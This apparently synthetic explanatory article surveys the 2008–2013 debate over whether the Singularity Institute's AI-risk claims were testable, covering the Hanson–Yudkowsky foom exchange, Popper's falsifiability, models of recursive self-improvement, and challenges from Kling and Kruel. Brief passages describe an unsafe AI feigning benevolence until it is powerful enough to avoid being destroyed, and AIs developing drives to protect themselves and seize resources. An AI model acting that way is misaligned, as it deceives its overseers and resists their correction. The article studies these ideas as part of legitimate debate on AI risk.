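# Demands for testable predictions from early AI risk theorists, 2008–2013

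## What the Singularity Institute claimed and what a testable claim is

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI or SI), renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was a small American nonprofit. It argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could wipe them out, and that the way to prevent this was to work out in advance how to give such a machine the right goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, wrote much of the case for this view. Between 2008 and 2013, economists, bloggers, forum members and a charity evaluator repeatedly asked the Institute, in various forms, what its warnings predicted and what it would have to see before giving them up.

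Most of the argument took place on blogs. It began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic mistakes in thinking. Its primary contributors, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*, were Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of the same circle, opened in 2009, and much of the debate moved there. GiveWell, which studies charities and recommends a few of them to donors, got involved because its followers asked it to. Its first public comment was the post GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), whose writer admitted to knowing only what came from the two blogs and the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. GiveWell later published several of its conversations with the Institute and its supporters. According to notes that Holden Karnofsky (2011) of GiveWell took at one of them, the Institute had only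 four full-time employees and spent about $500,000 a year. Between a third and a half of its past year's income had come from one investor, Peter Thiel.

### The argument in five steps

Three summaries of the Institute's case share the same basic argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) is a short version for newcomers. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) restates the case in six points in order to criticise it. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) condenses it again.

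1. Advanced AI is possible: people can eventually build a machine at least as intelligent as they are.
2. It may improve itself quickly, using each gain in ability to make the next.
3. It will pursue goals, choosing whatever actions best bring about certain outcomes.
4. Most goals it might have are bad for people, even if nobody intended harm.
5. So its makers must get the goals right beforehand.

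Steps 1 and 2 concern takeoff, an AI's rise from below human ability to far above it. Steps 3 to 5 concern the goal system, the part of an AI that determines which outcomes it works to bring about. Whether takeoff is fast or slow, the resulting machine's goals might or might not match people's. This distinction caused a misunderstanding between Hanson and Yudkowsky in the first week of their debate. In a post of 16 November 2008, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that the word referred to an AI's final values and behaviour, and that a mind more powerful than all its rivals could still be Friendly. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence.

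The Institute was cautious about step 1. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but that nobody could rule it out either. They were bolder about how fast AI would then improve. An AI that could do AI research would speed up that research, while diminishing returns would slow it down as the easy improvements ran out. They expected the speedup to outweigh the slowdown, for two main reasons. First, the obstacle to powerful AI was probably software, so by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough hardware to run many fast copies. Second, humans were the first species able to build a technological civilisation and possibly the least intelligent that could have done so, which would leave room for much greater intelligence.

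The Institute used "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI improving its own design, then using the gain to improve it further. It called this a "hard takeoff", or "foom", if it happened too fast for people to react. In 2010 the Institute wrote that an intelligence explosion "may be sudden", but by 2013 the Institute, by then called MIRI, was writing that it *will* reach very high levels of intelligence before it runs out of quick improvements.

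Four of the five theses of 2013 are about goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, a powerful mind could have almost any set of preferences, such as wanting only to have as many paperclips as possible. According to the convergent instrumental goals thesis, most final goals share some intermediate goals. For example, matter and energy are useful both for making paperclips and for filling a galaxy with happy beings. The Institute therefore thought that a powerful mind could kill people merely by being indifferent to them. The other two theses are reasons why a rough approximation of human values would not be good enough. Human values are complicated, according to the complexity thesis, and leaving out one part of them may lose nearly everything of value, according to the fragility thesis. Similarly, dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar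 to the person you wanted.

The word "beforehand" in step 5 depends on the Institute's claim that an AI's makers could not count on a slow takeoff or on seeing the AI's faults. If they had both, they could correct its goals as they went along. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Institute, told GiveWell in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) that hard takeoffs are one-way transitions which people can neither steer nor reverse. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it. Their remedy was Friendly AI, meaning an advanced AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way through perhaps a million successive changes to its own code.

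### What makes a claim testable

MIRI presented its theses as answers to "purely factual questions about AI". It is reasonable to ask what facts would count against any factual claim, and the people who asked this of MIRI usually drew, knowingly or not, on the philosopher Karl Popper.

Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, when many of his friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler, whose theories seemed to explain whatever happened. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to him to fit Adler's theory. Adler had never seen the child, but he immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". His theory could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by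 contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would seem slightly out of place during an eclipse, and it would have been refuted if the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 had found no such shift. Popper concluded that a good scientific theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is.

He meant this as a way to distinguish science from other kinds of thinking, not as a test of truth. He thought Freud and Adler had seen some important things correctly. If a step in the Institute's argument forbids nothing, it may still be true, but no observation could have shown it to be false.

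Popper (1983) made the definition stricter in *Realism and the Aim of Science*. A statement is falsifiable if at least one logically possible observation would contradict it, whether or not anyone can make that observation. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it, but a statement that something merely exists is not. Popper's example is the claim that there is a ceremony which, if performed exactly, forces the devil to appear. One success would prove the claim, but a hundred failures would not refute it, since the performers might have left out an essential detail. Popper also noted that someone who sees a black swan can always cheat by saying that it is not really a swan, because swans are white by nature. He therefore wanted anyone who calls a theory scientific to say in advance what they would accept as a refutation, which is close to what the Institute's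 critics asked of it.

By this standard, some of the five steps are more testable than others. One success would prove that "advanced AI is possible", but no number of failures would refute it. The same is true of the orthogonality thesis, which says that certain minds could exist. "An intelligence explosion may be sudden" is compatible with a slow one. The 2013 version is more testable, because an AI that could rewrite its own algorithms but stalled slightly above human level would count against it. But that version is about a "sufficiently smart" AI, so a defender could always reply that the one that stalled was not smart enough.

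The Institute's claims could be testable without naming a year. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including conditional claims ("if X happens, Y will follow") and claims that something is impossible. For instance, the law of conservation of energy predicts that no perpetual motion machine will work. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) had earlier defined a prediction more simply, as something that constrains what we expect of the future.

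A date from the Institute for the arrival of AI would have been easy to check, but there was good reason not to insist on one. Researchers at the Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which said when it would arrive. Armstrong and colleagues found that the experts' dates were as scattered as everyone else's, and that over a third of all the dates lay 15 to 25 years after the person made the prediction. There is little reason to think the Institute's own date would have been any better.

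The wide definition suits the Institute, with which Sotala was affiliated, because it gives credit for claims that have no date attached. But it can also reveal weaknesses in a claim. Armstrong and colleagues applied it to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, on which the Institute relied for steps 3 and 4. Omohundro argued that AIs of ordinary design would develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues distinguished a weak claim, that such AIs *could* develop these drives, from a strong one, that they very likely *would*. They thought the weak claim was almost certainly true, but the strong claim depended on assumptions for which Omohundro had given no real evidence. Humans have goals, yet plenty of them turn down power or make no effort to improve themselves. The weak claim rules out very little, and the Institute's conclusion needs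 something close to the strong one.

Asking whether a claim is testable can mean at least three different things, and the critics often ran them together.

- Does the claim forbid anything? A horoscope that promises "a week of challenges and opportunities" does not. A forecast of no rain before noon does.
- Can anyone check it before the danger arrives? Suppose a surveyor says that your cellar will flood in the first heavy storm. The claim is perfectly definite, but if you wait for the storm you will learn the answer along with the damage. A cracked drain, found in dry weather, would be evidence in time to act on.
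- Can anyone check it safely? You can find out this evening whether a wild mushroom is poisonous by eating it. It is wiser to show it to someone who knows mushrooms.

A claim can do well on one of these and badly on another. "If people build a superintelligent AI without special care over its goals, it will destroy them" forbids a definite outcome, namely that they build one carelessly and live on unharmed. Nobody would choose to check it that way. Robin Hanson's demand that ideas be tested where data exist amounts to asking for the cracked drain. The reply that the first critical try allows no safe experiment is about the mushroom. (The first critical try is the first use of an AI so powerful that nobody could correct a failure afterwards.)

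The complaints in GiveWell's exchanges also differ in this way, so answering one does not answer the other. In the 2011 conversation with Tallinn, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. He was questioning whether the claims ruled out any outcome. A year later, Karnofsky objected to placing an enormous bet on a theory "with no experimentation to test the theory first". He was worried about whether the theory could be tested safely, and he had in mind the Institute's remedy, Friendly AI, more than its warning.

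Popper's test has only two outcomes, but most of the evidence in this dispute is a matter of degree. An observation shifts belief towards whichever of two rival hypotheses made it more likely. If a damp cellar floor is four times as probable with a cracked drain as with a sound one, finding the floor damp multiplies the odds of a cracked drain by four. An observation that was equally likely under both hypotheses doesn't change the odds, however well it fits either of them. So if the Institute was right that an unsafe AI would behave well too, good behaviour by an AI clever enough to pretend would be weak evidence that it was safe.

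### The main exchanges

- 12 November 2008: Hanson opens the debate on Overcoming Bias with the post *Fund UberTool?*
- 3 December 2008: Hanson publishes *Test Near, Apply Far*, a date confirmed by MinibearRex (2012), who reran the old posts on LessWrong.
- 29 June 2010: GiveWell comments on the Institute for the first time.
- February 2011: Karnofsky interviews the Institute's staff.
- 10 May 2011: Karnofsky and Amodei talk to Tallinn by phone, and emails follow.
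- June 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records.
- 2012: Karnofsky posts his critique on LessWrong. By September Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, have replied.
- 5 May 2013: MIRI publishes its five theses.
- 2013: MIRI brings out the 2008 debate as a book, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returns to the question of takeoff at length.

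## Robin Hanson's demand that ideas be tested where data exist

On 2 December 2008, three weeks into the debate on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky explained in *Hard Takeoff* why he expected AI to improve so suddenly. He built much of the explanation from his own concepts, such as the "resource bonanza". Suppose an AI is improving itself so slowly that its next round of changes will take fifty years, and it then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. With that much more computing power, each improvement might lead to more than one further improvement, just as a pile of uranium can go critical when someone adds more uranium. Yudkowsky thought that no mathematics could predict the course of such a takeoff, because it would involve too many jumps and bottlenecks, so he made only a qualitative prediction: "AI go FOOM."

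A prediction like that includes no curve that a sceptic could compare with data. Hanson answered the next day with *Test Near, Apply Far*, a short post about how to judge new concepts. It mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor AI.

### Why new concepts need near cases

Hanson started from the premise that anyone can invent new mechanisms and endless new ways of dividing up the world. He argued that a good one gives insights that other concepts don't easily give, and that this should be tested "nearby", where people already know a lot. He wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things", because people know little about distant subjects and have to rely on concepts that have already worked.

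One of Hanson's three examples concerned prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Companies often asked him whether these markets could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on questions that allow many similar forecasts in a short time and a comparison with some rival method. A firm could, for instance, run a market on its sales every month for two years and compare the results with the sales department's own forecasts. It would then have 24 comparisons, whereas a market on the state of the world in 2060 could be checked only once, in 2060.

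Similarly, someone with a theory of how Newton and Einstein made their great leaps should check whether it also explains more ordinary insights, because such geniuses are rare and we know little about how they thought. And someone who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the voids between galaxies should ask where people could find or make some nearby.

"Near" in this argument means well known and has little to do with distance. The eclipse test of Einstein's theory used light from distant stars, but astronomers knew exactly where those stars ought to appear.

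Hanson's demand also differs from Popper's requirement that a theory rule out some outcomes, because Hanson asked whether the theory's concepts had already proved reliable. A numerologist's prediction that the world will end next Tuesday is falsifiable, but it is no reason to worry, since numerology has no record of getting anything right. Yudkowsky could therefore have named many outcomes that his theory ruled out without satisfying Hanson.

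### Who could have foreseen human intelligence?

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by testing Hanson's own rule. He asked which concepts anyone could have tested, before human intelligence appeared, that would have helped them foresee it. He also noted that some people had predicted that autumn's financial crisis well enough to make money from it, and asked whether anyone could have done so by following Hanson's advice.

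Hanson answered only the question about humans. He wrote that it was very hard to say what evidence would have been "near" for imaginary creatures who knew the Earth's history up to that point, and that some of them might not have had enough of it to do a decent job.

This concession matters because an observer three million years ago who trusted only tested concepts might have expected more of the same, just before one of the largest changes in the history of life. But untested concepts would not necessarily have served the observer better. Someone who thought of general intelligence would have been right, but someone else might have been equally excited about the future of flight or venom. Without similar cases to test them on, neither person would have had much reason to prefer one idea to the other.

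Yudkowsky had shown that Hanson's rule can miss an unprecedented event, but he had not offered a better way to pick the right new idea. The rule supports low confidence in untested forecasts, but not confidence that they are false, and this difference matters when the forecast is that everyone may die.

### The same history fits several models

Yudkowsky's full reply, *Underconstrained Abstractions*, followed on 4 December. He agreed that it was good to use concepts that people can check against history, and said he did so when he could. For example, anyone could compare animals with large and small brains to see whether natural selection had run into diminishing returns, or look at existing AI programs and see that they hardly ever shared what they had learned. But he regarded using such concepts as one trick among many for thinking about the future.

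He pointed out that he could have made his case sound better tested than it was. He had given several reasons why AI might improve abruptly, not all of which had to be true for his case to hold. If he had discussed only the sharp rise in ability from apes to humans, his story would have been simple and would have seemed to rest on historical fact. But the history would not have shown that his explanation of the rise was right, because more than one model can fit the same facts. He called this problem underconstraint.

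Hanson took his example from economics, his own field. In theories of "endogenous growth", economists try to explain where improvements in productivity come from instead of taking them as given. In one of these theories, people make new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine N ideas three at a time, there are N!/(3!(N − 3)!) possible combinations. Ten ideas give 120 combinations, a hundred give 161,700, and a thousand give about 166 million. There are soon far more combinations than anyone can explore, so growth depends on how many people are exploring them.

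The theory's fit to the growth figures depends only on that last step. If people combined ideas in pairs, a hundred ideas would give 4,950 combinations, which could still be too many to explore, and the theory would fit just as well. So a good fit is evidence that ideas outnumber the people who can use them, but not evidence for the formula. Yudkowsky doubted even the surplus of ideas, and said that his friends in venture capital would laugh at the notion of an unlimited supply of really good ones.

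A model can also fit the past without settling how to apply it to the future. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power a human brain uses, then extended the trend in computing to see when machines would match it. Yudkowsky complained that Moravec had spent far longer on the estimate than on whether an AI would need the same amount of power, or whether to expect AI as soon as a supercomputer was big enough. He also said that Moravec's calculations implied AI by about 2008. That was a little unfair, since Moravec had put machines of human ability about forty years ahead. But the gap between the two dates tends to support Yudkowsky's point, because the same hardware trend gave different dates depending on whether the machine only had to exist or also had to be cheap.

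### Three readings of Moore's law

Yudkowsky's best example was Moore's law, which in the version he used is the observation that computing power doubles every eighteen months. He asked what this growth depends on and gave three possible answers.

- Calendar time. Computing power doubles as the months go by, whatever else happens.
- Investment. Spending on factories and research has also grown exponentially, and faster than computing power, so each doubling costs more than the last.
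- Researcher effort. Chips improve because researchers think about them, and human researchers think at a more or less constant speed.

Which answer is right matters little as long as people do the research and the money keeps coming, but it matters enormously once computers do the research. Suppose that software as fast as a human researcher takes over chip design and moves to the new chips after every doubling. For the investment reading, also suppose that each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before and that the budget stays flat. The next four doublings would then take the following times, in months.

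| What progress depends on | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| Investment, with a flat budget | 18 | 36 | 72 | 144 | 270 |
| Researcher effort | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 33.75 |

In the investment row, doubling the speed doubles the amount of research done, but the next doubling requires four times as much, so progress slows. In the researcher effort row, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so any number of doublings takes no more than 36 months in total.

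The same result follows from a short equation. Let S be the speed of the chips. With human researchers, dS/dt = kS, which gives exponential growth. If the researchers also run at speed S, the equation becomes dS/dt = kS². Starting from S = 1, its solution is S = 1/(1 − kt), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1/k. With a doubling time of eighteen months, that takes about 26 months, which is sooner than in the table because the researchers speed up continuously instead of only after each doubling. Real chips can't become infinitely fast, and Yudkowsky claimed only that the equation would hold for as long as Moore's law would have held anyway.

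All the data available in 2008 came from a world in which humans designed the chips, so it could not show which row of the table was right. Yudkowsky thought the calendar reading was absurd, because the history of computing would surely not have followed the same timetable if the researchers had been running on the latest chips for fifty years. That argument rules out the calendar reading but does not decide between the other two, and Yudkowsky needed something close to researcher effort, or at least diminishing returns much milder than those in the table.

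Yudkowsky developed the thought in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a later post in the same debate. A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run, and one that optimises code can be used on itself. It gets faster once and then stops improving, which Yudkowsky compared to buying a single bond. He thought that an AI improving itself would be like an investor who reinvests the interest. Someone with $100,000 in bonds at 5% who reinvests 80% of the interest gets compound growth of 4% a year. He called Moore's law a red herring for predicting when such an AI would arrive.

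### Did Hanson's own model pass the test?

The debate's sharpest exchange about method took place in the comments under *Underconstrained Abstractions*. Hanson first asked whether Yudkowsky concluded from the flaws in one growth model that the whole field was useless as a source of concepts, or that his own concepts were just as good. Hanson then asked whether anyone had published the finding that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on brain size. If it was Yudkowsky's own result, Hanson said, it seemed quite publishable, though a journal would want more analysis.

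Yudkowsky did not know whether anyone had studied it. His evidence was that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and that evolution had apparently not needed a thousand times as much selection to produce it. He thought this was enough for his purposes. Hanson thought it was nowhere near enough, and he was right to press the point. You can't infer much about returns from a ratio of brain sizes unless you can also measure how much more the larger brain can do and how much selection it took to produce it. This was one of the concepts Yudkowsky had said could be checked against history, but he hadn't checked it.

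Hanson then complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to believe new theories that nobody had vetted. Hanson said he tried to use concepts that hundreds of researchers in a field had spent decades comparing with one another and with data. He also objected to Yudkowsky's word "verify", because he had only asked people to "vet and validate" their concepts, which was a lower standard.

The milder wording weakens the argument from underconstraint. If three models fit the past equally well, the past has verified none of them, but all three may still deserve more trust than a model nobody has compared with anything. Vetting can't help, though, when the models that pass disagree about the future, as they do in the table above.

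Yudkowsky asked Hanson to suppose that in 1970 it had become possible to run a researcher as capable as a human on the computers of the day. He asked whether Moore's law would have continued at the same rate, which concepts Hanson would use to answer, and whether hundreds of researchers had vetted those concepts.

Hanson cited his 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which added computer-based workers to one of the simplest models of endogenous growth. He called it "an early and crude attempt" of a promising kind. Yudkowsky read it on the spot and objected that, as far as he could see, the paper left out minds that were *faster* than human ones. In his reading, it only made more workers available at a lower price as computers improved, and it took Moore's law as given. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it became unvetted. He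 wanted Hanson to state his criterion "aloud for all to hear", because otherwise Hanson might be applying it only to models whose conclusions he disliked.

Hanson defended the model's ingredients. It used "learning by doing", in which productivity rises with practice, as when a shipyard builds its tenth ship in fewer hours than its first. Economists usually begin with a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied that number and speed are not interchangeable, because nine women can't have a baby in one month. He argued that if chips become a hundred times as fast, their owner can run a hundred times as many researchers, the same researchers a hundred times as fast, or any mixture, and will choose whatever works best. The effect on research must therefore be at least as large as speeding up time a hundredfold.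 Hanson allowed that it would be reasonable to model research as depending on workers' speed in a different way from other labour.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Hanson's paper left out the case Yudkowsky cared about, and a new application of a standard component is still untested. But Yudkowsky's hundredfold figure holds only if research consists entirely of thinking, and chip designers also have to wait for factories to make the chips. If that wait takes up a fifth of an eighteen-month cycle, thinking a hundred times faster shortens the cycle to a little under four months. If the whole cycle were thinking, it would shrink to under six days.

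Hanson did give a criterion, though in reply to another reader in the same thread. He said that vetting was a matter of degree, as was the distance between a new case and the cases on which people had tested a concept. People could use unvetted ideas but should be less confident in them. He added that he had never said productivity could not "go through the roof" in a model with well-vetted concepts. This standard is sensible but loose. It gives Hanson a clear advantage over talk of resource bonanzas, but only a small one over Yudkowsky's simple model of researchers who speed up along with their chips.

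### Testing "recursion" on ordinary growth

In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, also posted on 4 December, Hanson himself tried a test on Yudkowsky's central concept. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI's growth would be either too slow to matter or too fast to follow, since it was unlikely to land in the narrow range of speeds between them. He called this kind of argument an antiprediction. Hanson imagined a new company that reasons the same way. It examines many models of demand for its product and finds that in nearly all of them demand grows either slowly, so that investors lose most of a million dollars, or fast, so that they make billions. Even a 0.1% chance of the fast case would then justify the investment. But very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions, no matter how many models imply that they could.

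Hanson then looked for everyday cases of "recursion", which he took to mean one kind of growth making other kinds easier, and found that they were common. For example, a larger population has more people to invent things, and cheaper transport lets firms serve wider markets. Yet few nations or species grow a thousandfold. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law forbids explosive growth, and that he too expected the vast majority of AIs not to take off.

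He also gave a narrower definition, under which a process is recursive if its final output feeds back into the design of whatever does the improving near the start of the chain. Minds designing better minds would be an example. Hanson thought transport still qualified, because cheaper transport allows a more specialised economy, which then develops better transport.

Yudkowsky's distinction is real, since better roads do not give engineers better brains. But the more narrowly he defined recursion, the fewer familiar cases it covered, and in 2008 no mind had completely redesigned itself. He could exclude Hanson's counterexamples only by also excluding most of the cases on which anyone could have tested the idea.

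Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on LessWrong, under Yudkowsky's post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). To take an "outside view" is to forecast something from the record of similar cases, ignoring the details of the case itself. This works well for predicting when students will finish their essays, since they tend to finish about a day before the deadline whatever they plan. Yudkowsky argued that it works badly for AI because people disagree about which cases are similar, a dispute he called "reference class tennis". Hanson picked the arrival of farming and industry, while Yudkowsky would have picked the origin of life.

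Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant to end the discussion, and that the important thing was how well grounded the concepts were. He suggested that Yudkowsky say what the words "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why that was acceptable in this case, and how others had fared when they used them. Yudkowsky said he had no problem with the request in that form. This is probably the fairest version of the demand, because Hanson asks for a track record without deciding beforehand whose comparison is right.

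### Hanson's position since the debate

Hanson has kept to this method. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he used data on innovations and academic citations to argue that AI would probably advance in many small steps rather than a few large ones. Despite his preference for well-tested concepts, he also thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too late.

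Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, went further, arguing that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a powerful thing before working out how to control it, because control depends on the details. Someone in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. A month later, Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, complained that he no longer seemed to be part of a conversation he had helped to start. According to the LessWrong post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* (2022), he found it implausible that being better at things has a "lumpy conceptual essence" which one AI could suddenly acquire, and he noted that the leading systems were close to one another in ability. The post described this as the crux of the disagreement. Hanson thought his opponents merely assumed the sudden jump, while Yudkowsky claimed to derive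 it from general principles.

Waiting for examples is a bigger step than distrusting new concepts, because it makes sense only if there will still be time to act once the examples exist. Hanson (2023) addressed this in *AI risk, again*, after ChatGPT had alarmed many of the people he followed on Twitter. He predicted from past trends that the world economy would enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy would double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary methods of testing large computer systems to reveal problems with an AI's goals.

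So the case for waiting depends heavily on how Hanson reads the trend, and the trend has very few points. In the version Yudkowsky had quoted on LessWrong, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years, before industry brought the doubling time down to about fifteen years. The doubling time therefore fell by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 60. Dividing fifteen years by each factor gives a next doubling time of three weeks to three months, and Yudkowsky reported Hanson's estimate as one to two weeks. Hanson's later phrase, "every few months or faster", covers all of these. But three jumps give little evidence about how long the next one will take, or whether it will spread through the whole economy, as Hanson expects, or begin inside one project.

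A LessWrong reader made much the same complaint in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He accepted that there was a trend but could not see what rule of inference allowed Hanson to extrapolate it. Hanson's general answer, in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), was that "economics is rather robust". Most economic theory describes the abstract agents of game theory, who always make the best possible move, so it should not break down when the agents are cleverer than people. That is a fair reason to use economics to study how AIs might bargain or compete, but it has much less bearing on how fast they can improve their own designs.

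Economists disagree about how much AI will speed up growth. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reported a warning from Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who now leads research at Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could cause explosive growth within three years. The economist Charles Jones expects modest effects for at least a decade or two, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electric light and other major inventions arrived. Both forecasts could turn out to be right, since Korinek's applies only if AI takes over AI research completely. That did not happen in any of the years behind the 2% trend, so the trend cannot show how fast the economy would grow if it did.

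## Critics who asked what would change the Institute's mind

Hanson asked whether the Institute's concepts had a track record. Other critics asked more bluntly what evidence would change its supporters' minds. Most of these exchanges took place on blogs and forums, so many of the answers came from readers who agreed with the Institute but did not speak for it.

### Kling's milestones

The earliest of these challenges was aimed at Hanson, not the Institute. In 2009 Hanson wrote that economists should listen more to engineers about which technologies will be feasible. Arnold Kling, an economist who thought AI would be very difficult, took this as advice to defer to the experts and declined to follow it in a post on Econlib (2009).

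Kling wrote that some engineers were sure people would someday reverse-engineer the human brain. He called this "a non-falsifiable statement" because a thousand years could pass without anyone doing it, and somebody could still say it would happen. Popper's example of a claim that some ceremony will summon the devil has the same defect. Kling wanted the engineers to set milestones and bet on when they would reach them, and he said he would probably bet against them.

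A milestone makes the claim "it can be done" testable. "Somebody will run a working copy of a mouse's brain on a computer by 2025" is a poor forecast, but at least everyone can see that. Betting also requires the two sides to agree beforehand on what would count as a working copy.

One of Kling's readers, Tom West, extended the complaint to "the singularity folk". He wrote that he kept looking for their milestones and was not encouraged by what he had found. Another reader, Zack M. Davis, pointed to the *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap*, a study of what it would take to copy a brain in software. West had never heard of it and thought it a big step towards less hand-waving.

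That was a good answer for people who expected AI to come from copying brains, because they could list the steps: finer scans, better models of neurons, and bigger computers. The Institute thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the right program, and it is hard to set milestones for an idea nobody has had yet, so the answer was less useful to the Institute.

Betting on a catastrophe is also difficult because a believer who wins can't collect. The sceptic can solve this by paying first, on condition that the believer pays back a larger sum if everyone is still alive on an agreed date. But the believer then has to name a date, and the Institute had good reason not to give one.

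The doubters' views were sometimes hard to test, too. A reader called Marcus predicted that when a machine learned on a serious scale, some people would deny that it was really learning. He thought nobody would be able to refute them, because they could always fall back on a vague idea of the brain as something more than it is.

### Kruel asks for the data

Alexander Kruel, posting as XiXiDu, brought the demand to LessWrong in August 2010 with *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* Kruel was a donor to the Institute. He later explained that he was looking for the best arguments against it because better-known critics would eventually find them. He also said more than once that he had very little formal education and could not judge the technical questions himself.

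He complained that the Institute's supporters used probabilities and utilities to justify their actions, and he could not find the data behind the numbers. The estimates seemed to rest only on one another, and he called the result "a castle in the air". No third party had examined it, yet people were donating considerable amounts of money. He compared an untested premise to a debt that grows with each further conclusion drawn from it and must eventually be paid in evidence.

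To see why this worried him, suppose that the Institute's conclusion depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The conclusion then has a probability of about 33%, which is more than enough reason to act when the outcome is human extinction. If each step has only a 20% chance, the probability falls to about one in 3,000. A reader who can't tell whether 80% or 20% is closer to the truth learns very little from being told that the argument is valid.

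One supporter, writing as Rain, said that an unfriendly AI was far more likely than a friendly one. Kruel replied that it was also more likely that a Klingon warbird could overpower the USS Enterprise. People can rank the chances of things inside a story without the story being true. Rain then compared the problem to throwing matter together at random, which is more likely to form useless clumps than a new laptop. This comparison is better because it gives a reason that doesn't depend on the story, which is that there are many more ways to miss a target than to hit it. But programmers don't throw code together at random, so the comparison doesn't show how often they would miss.

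Yudkowsky advised Kruel to discount the benefits of each charity by the probability that its claims were true, then give everything to whichever did the most good per dollar. Kruel asked where the formulas and variables were. The advice was sound, but it didn't help Kruel because he did not know what probability to use. Other replies questioned the demand itself. Yudkowsky treated some of the claims as antipredictions, which need less evidence than they seem to, and a commenter called wedrifid asked who would be insane enough to experiment with destroying the world.

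Kruel's lack of training made him easy to dismiss, but Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher listed on the Institute's website as an adviser, soon made a similar complaint. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the Institute's central warning and had had to construct one himself. He argued roughly that an advanced AI whose design nobody has proved to be Friendly will probably have a hard takeoff, and will then probably have values that leave no room for people. He thought this reconstruction made sense if one accepted its premises, but he didn't accept them.

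When LessWrong readers discussed the essay, one asked for a single link to a well-organised version of the argument. The closest suggestion was a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, but another reader found little in it like what Goertzel had asked for. Someone else recommended a two-page conference paper by Kaj Sotala. Kruel thought Sotala's paper made a good case for having an organisation like the Institute, but not for the Institute's estimates of the danger.

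Kruel then repeated his demands at greater length, asking for a list of the main premises, research by people outside the Institute, and estimates of how likely AI was to develop slowly or quickly. If someone told him that a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, he wrote, he would ask where the number came from, and he would not be satisfied with "do you have better data than me?" Wedrifid suspected that if the Institute met all these demands, Kruel would "find new rhetorical demands to make".

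The suspicion was a little unkind, but partly fair. Anyone who asks for evidence ought to say what would be enough, and Kruel mostly asked for documents. A paper with formulas might have contained the same guesses, written as variables. It would have helped him see which guess mattered most, but not whether any of them was right.

Kruel did suggest one test based on a real observation. If civilisations usually end by building an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, he asked, why do astronomers see no sign of this in the sky? A reader answered that such things would be hard to see in other galaxies. A more serious problem is that a Friendly AI might well spread through space too, in which case an empty sky is about equally likely whichever kind of AI civilisations tend to build. The empty sky is some evidence that technological civilisations are rare, a possibility Kruel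 mentioned, but it hardly bears on whether ours is in danger.

### What would surprise a believer?

Kruel put his question most directly in a later LessWrong thread, under a rerun of an old post about surprise. He asked how data could ever surprise someone who expected an AI to improve itself explosively, or whether the singularity was "always near" for such people.

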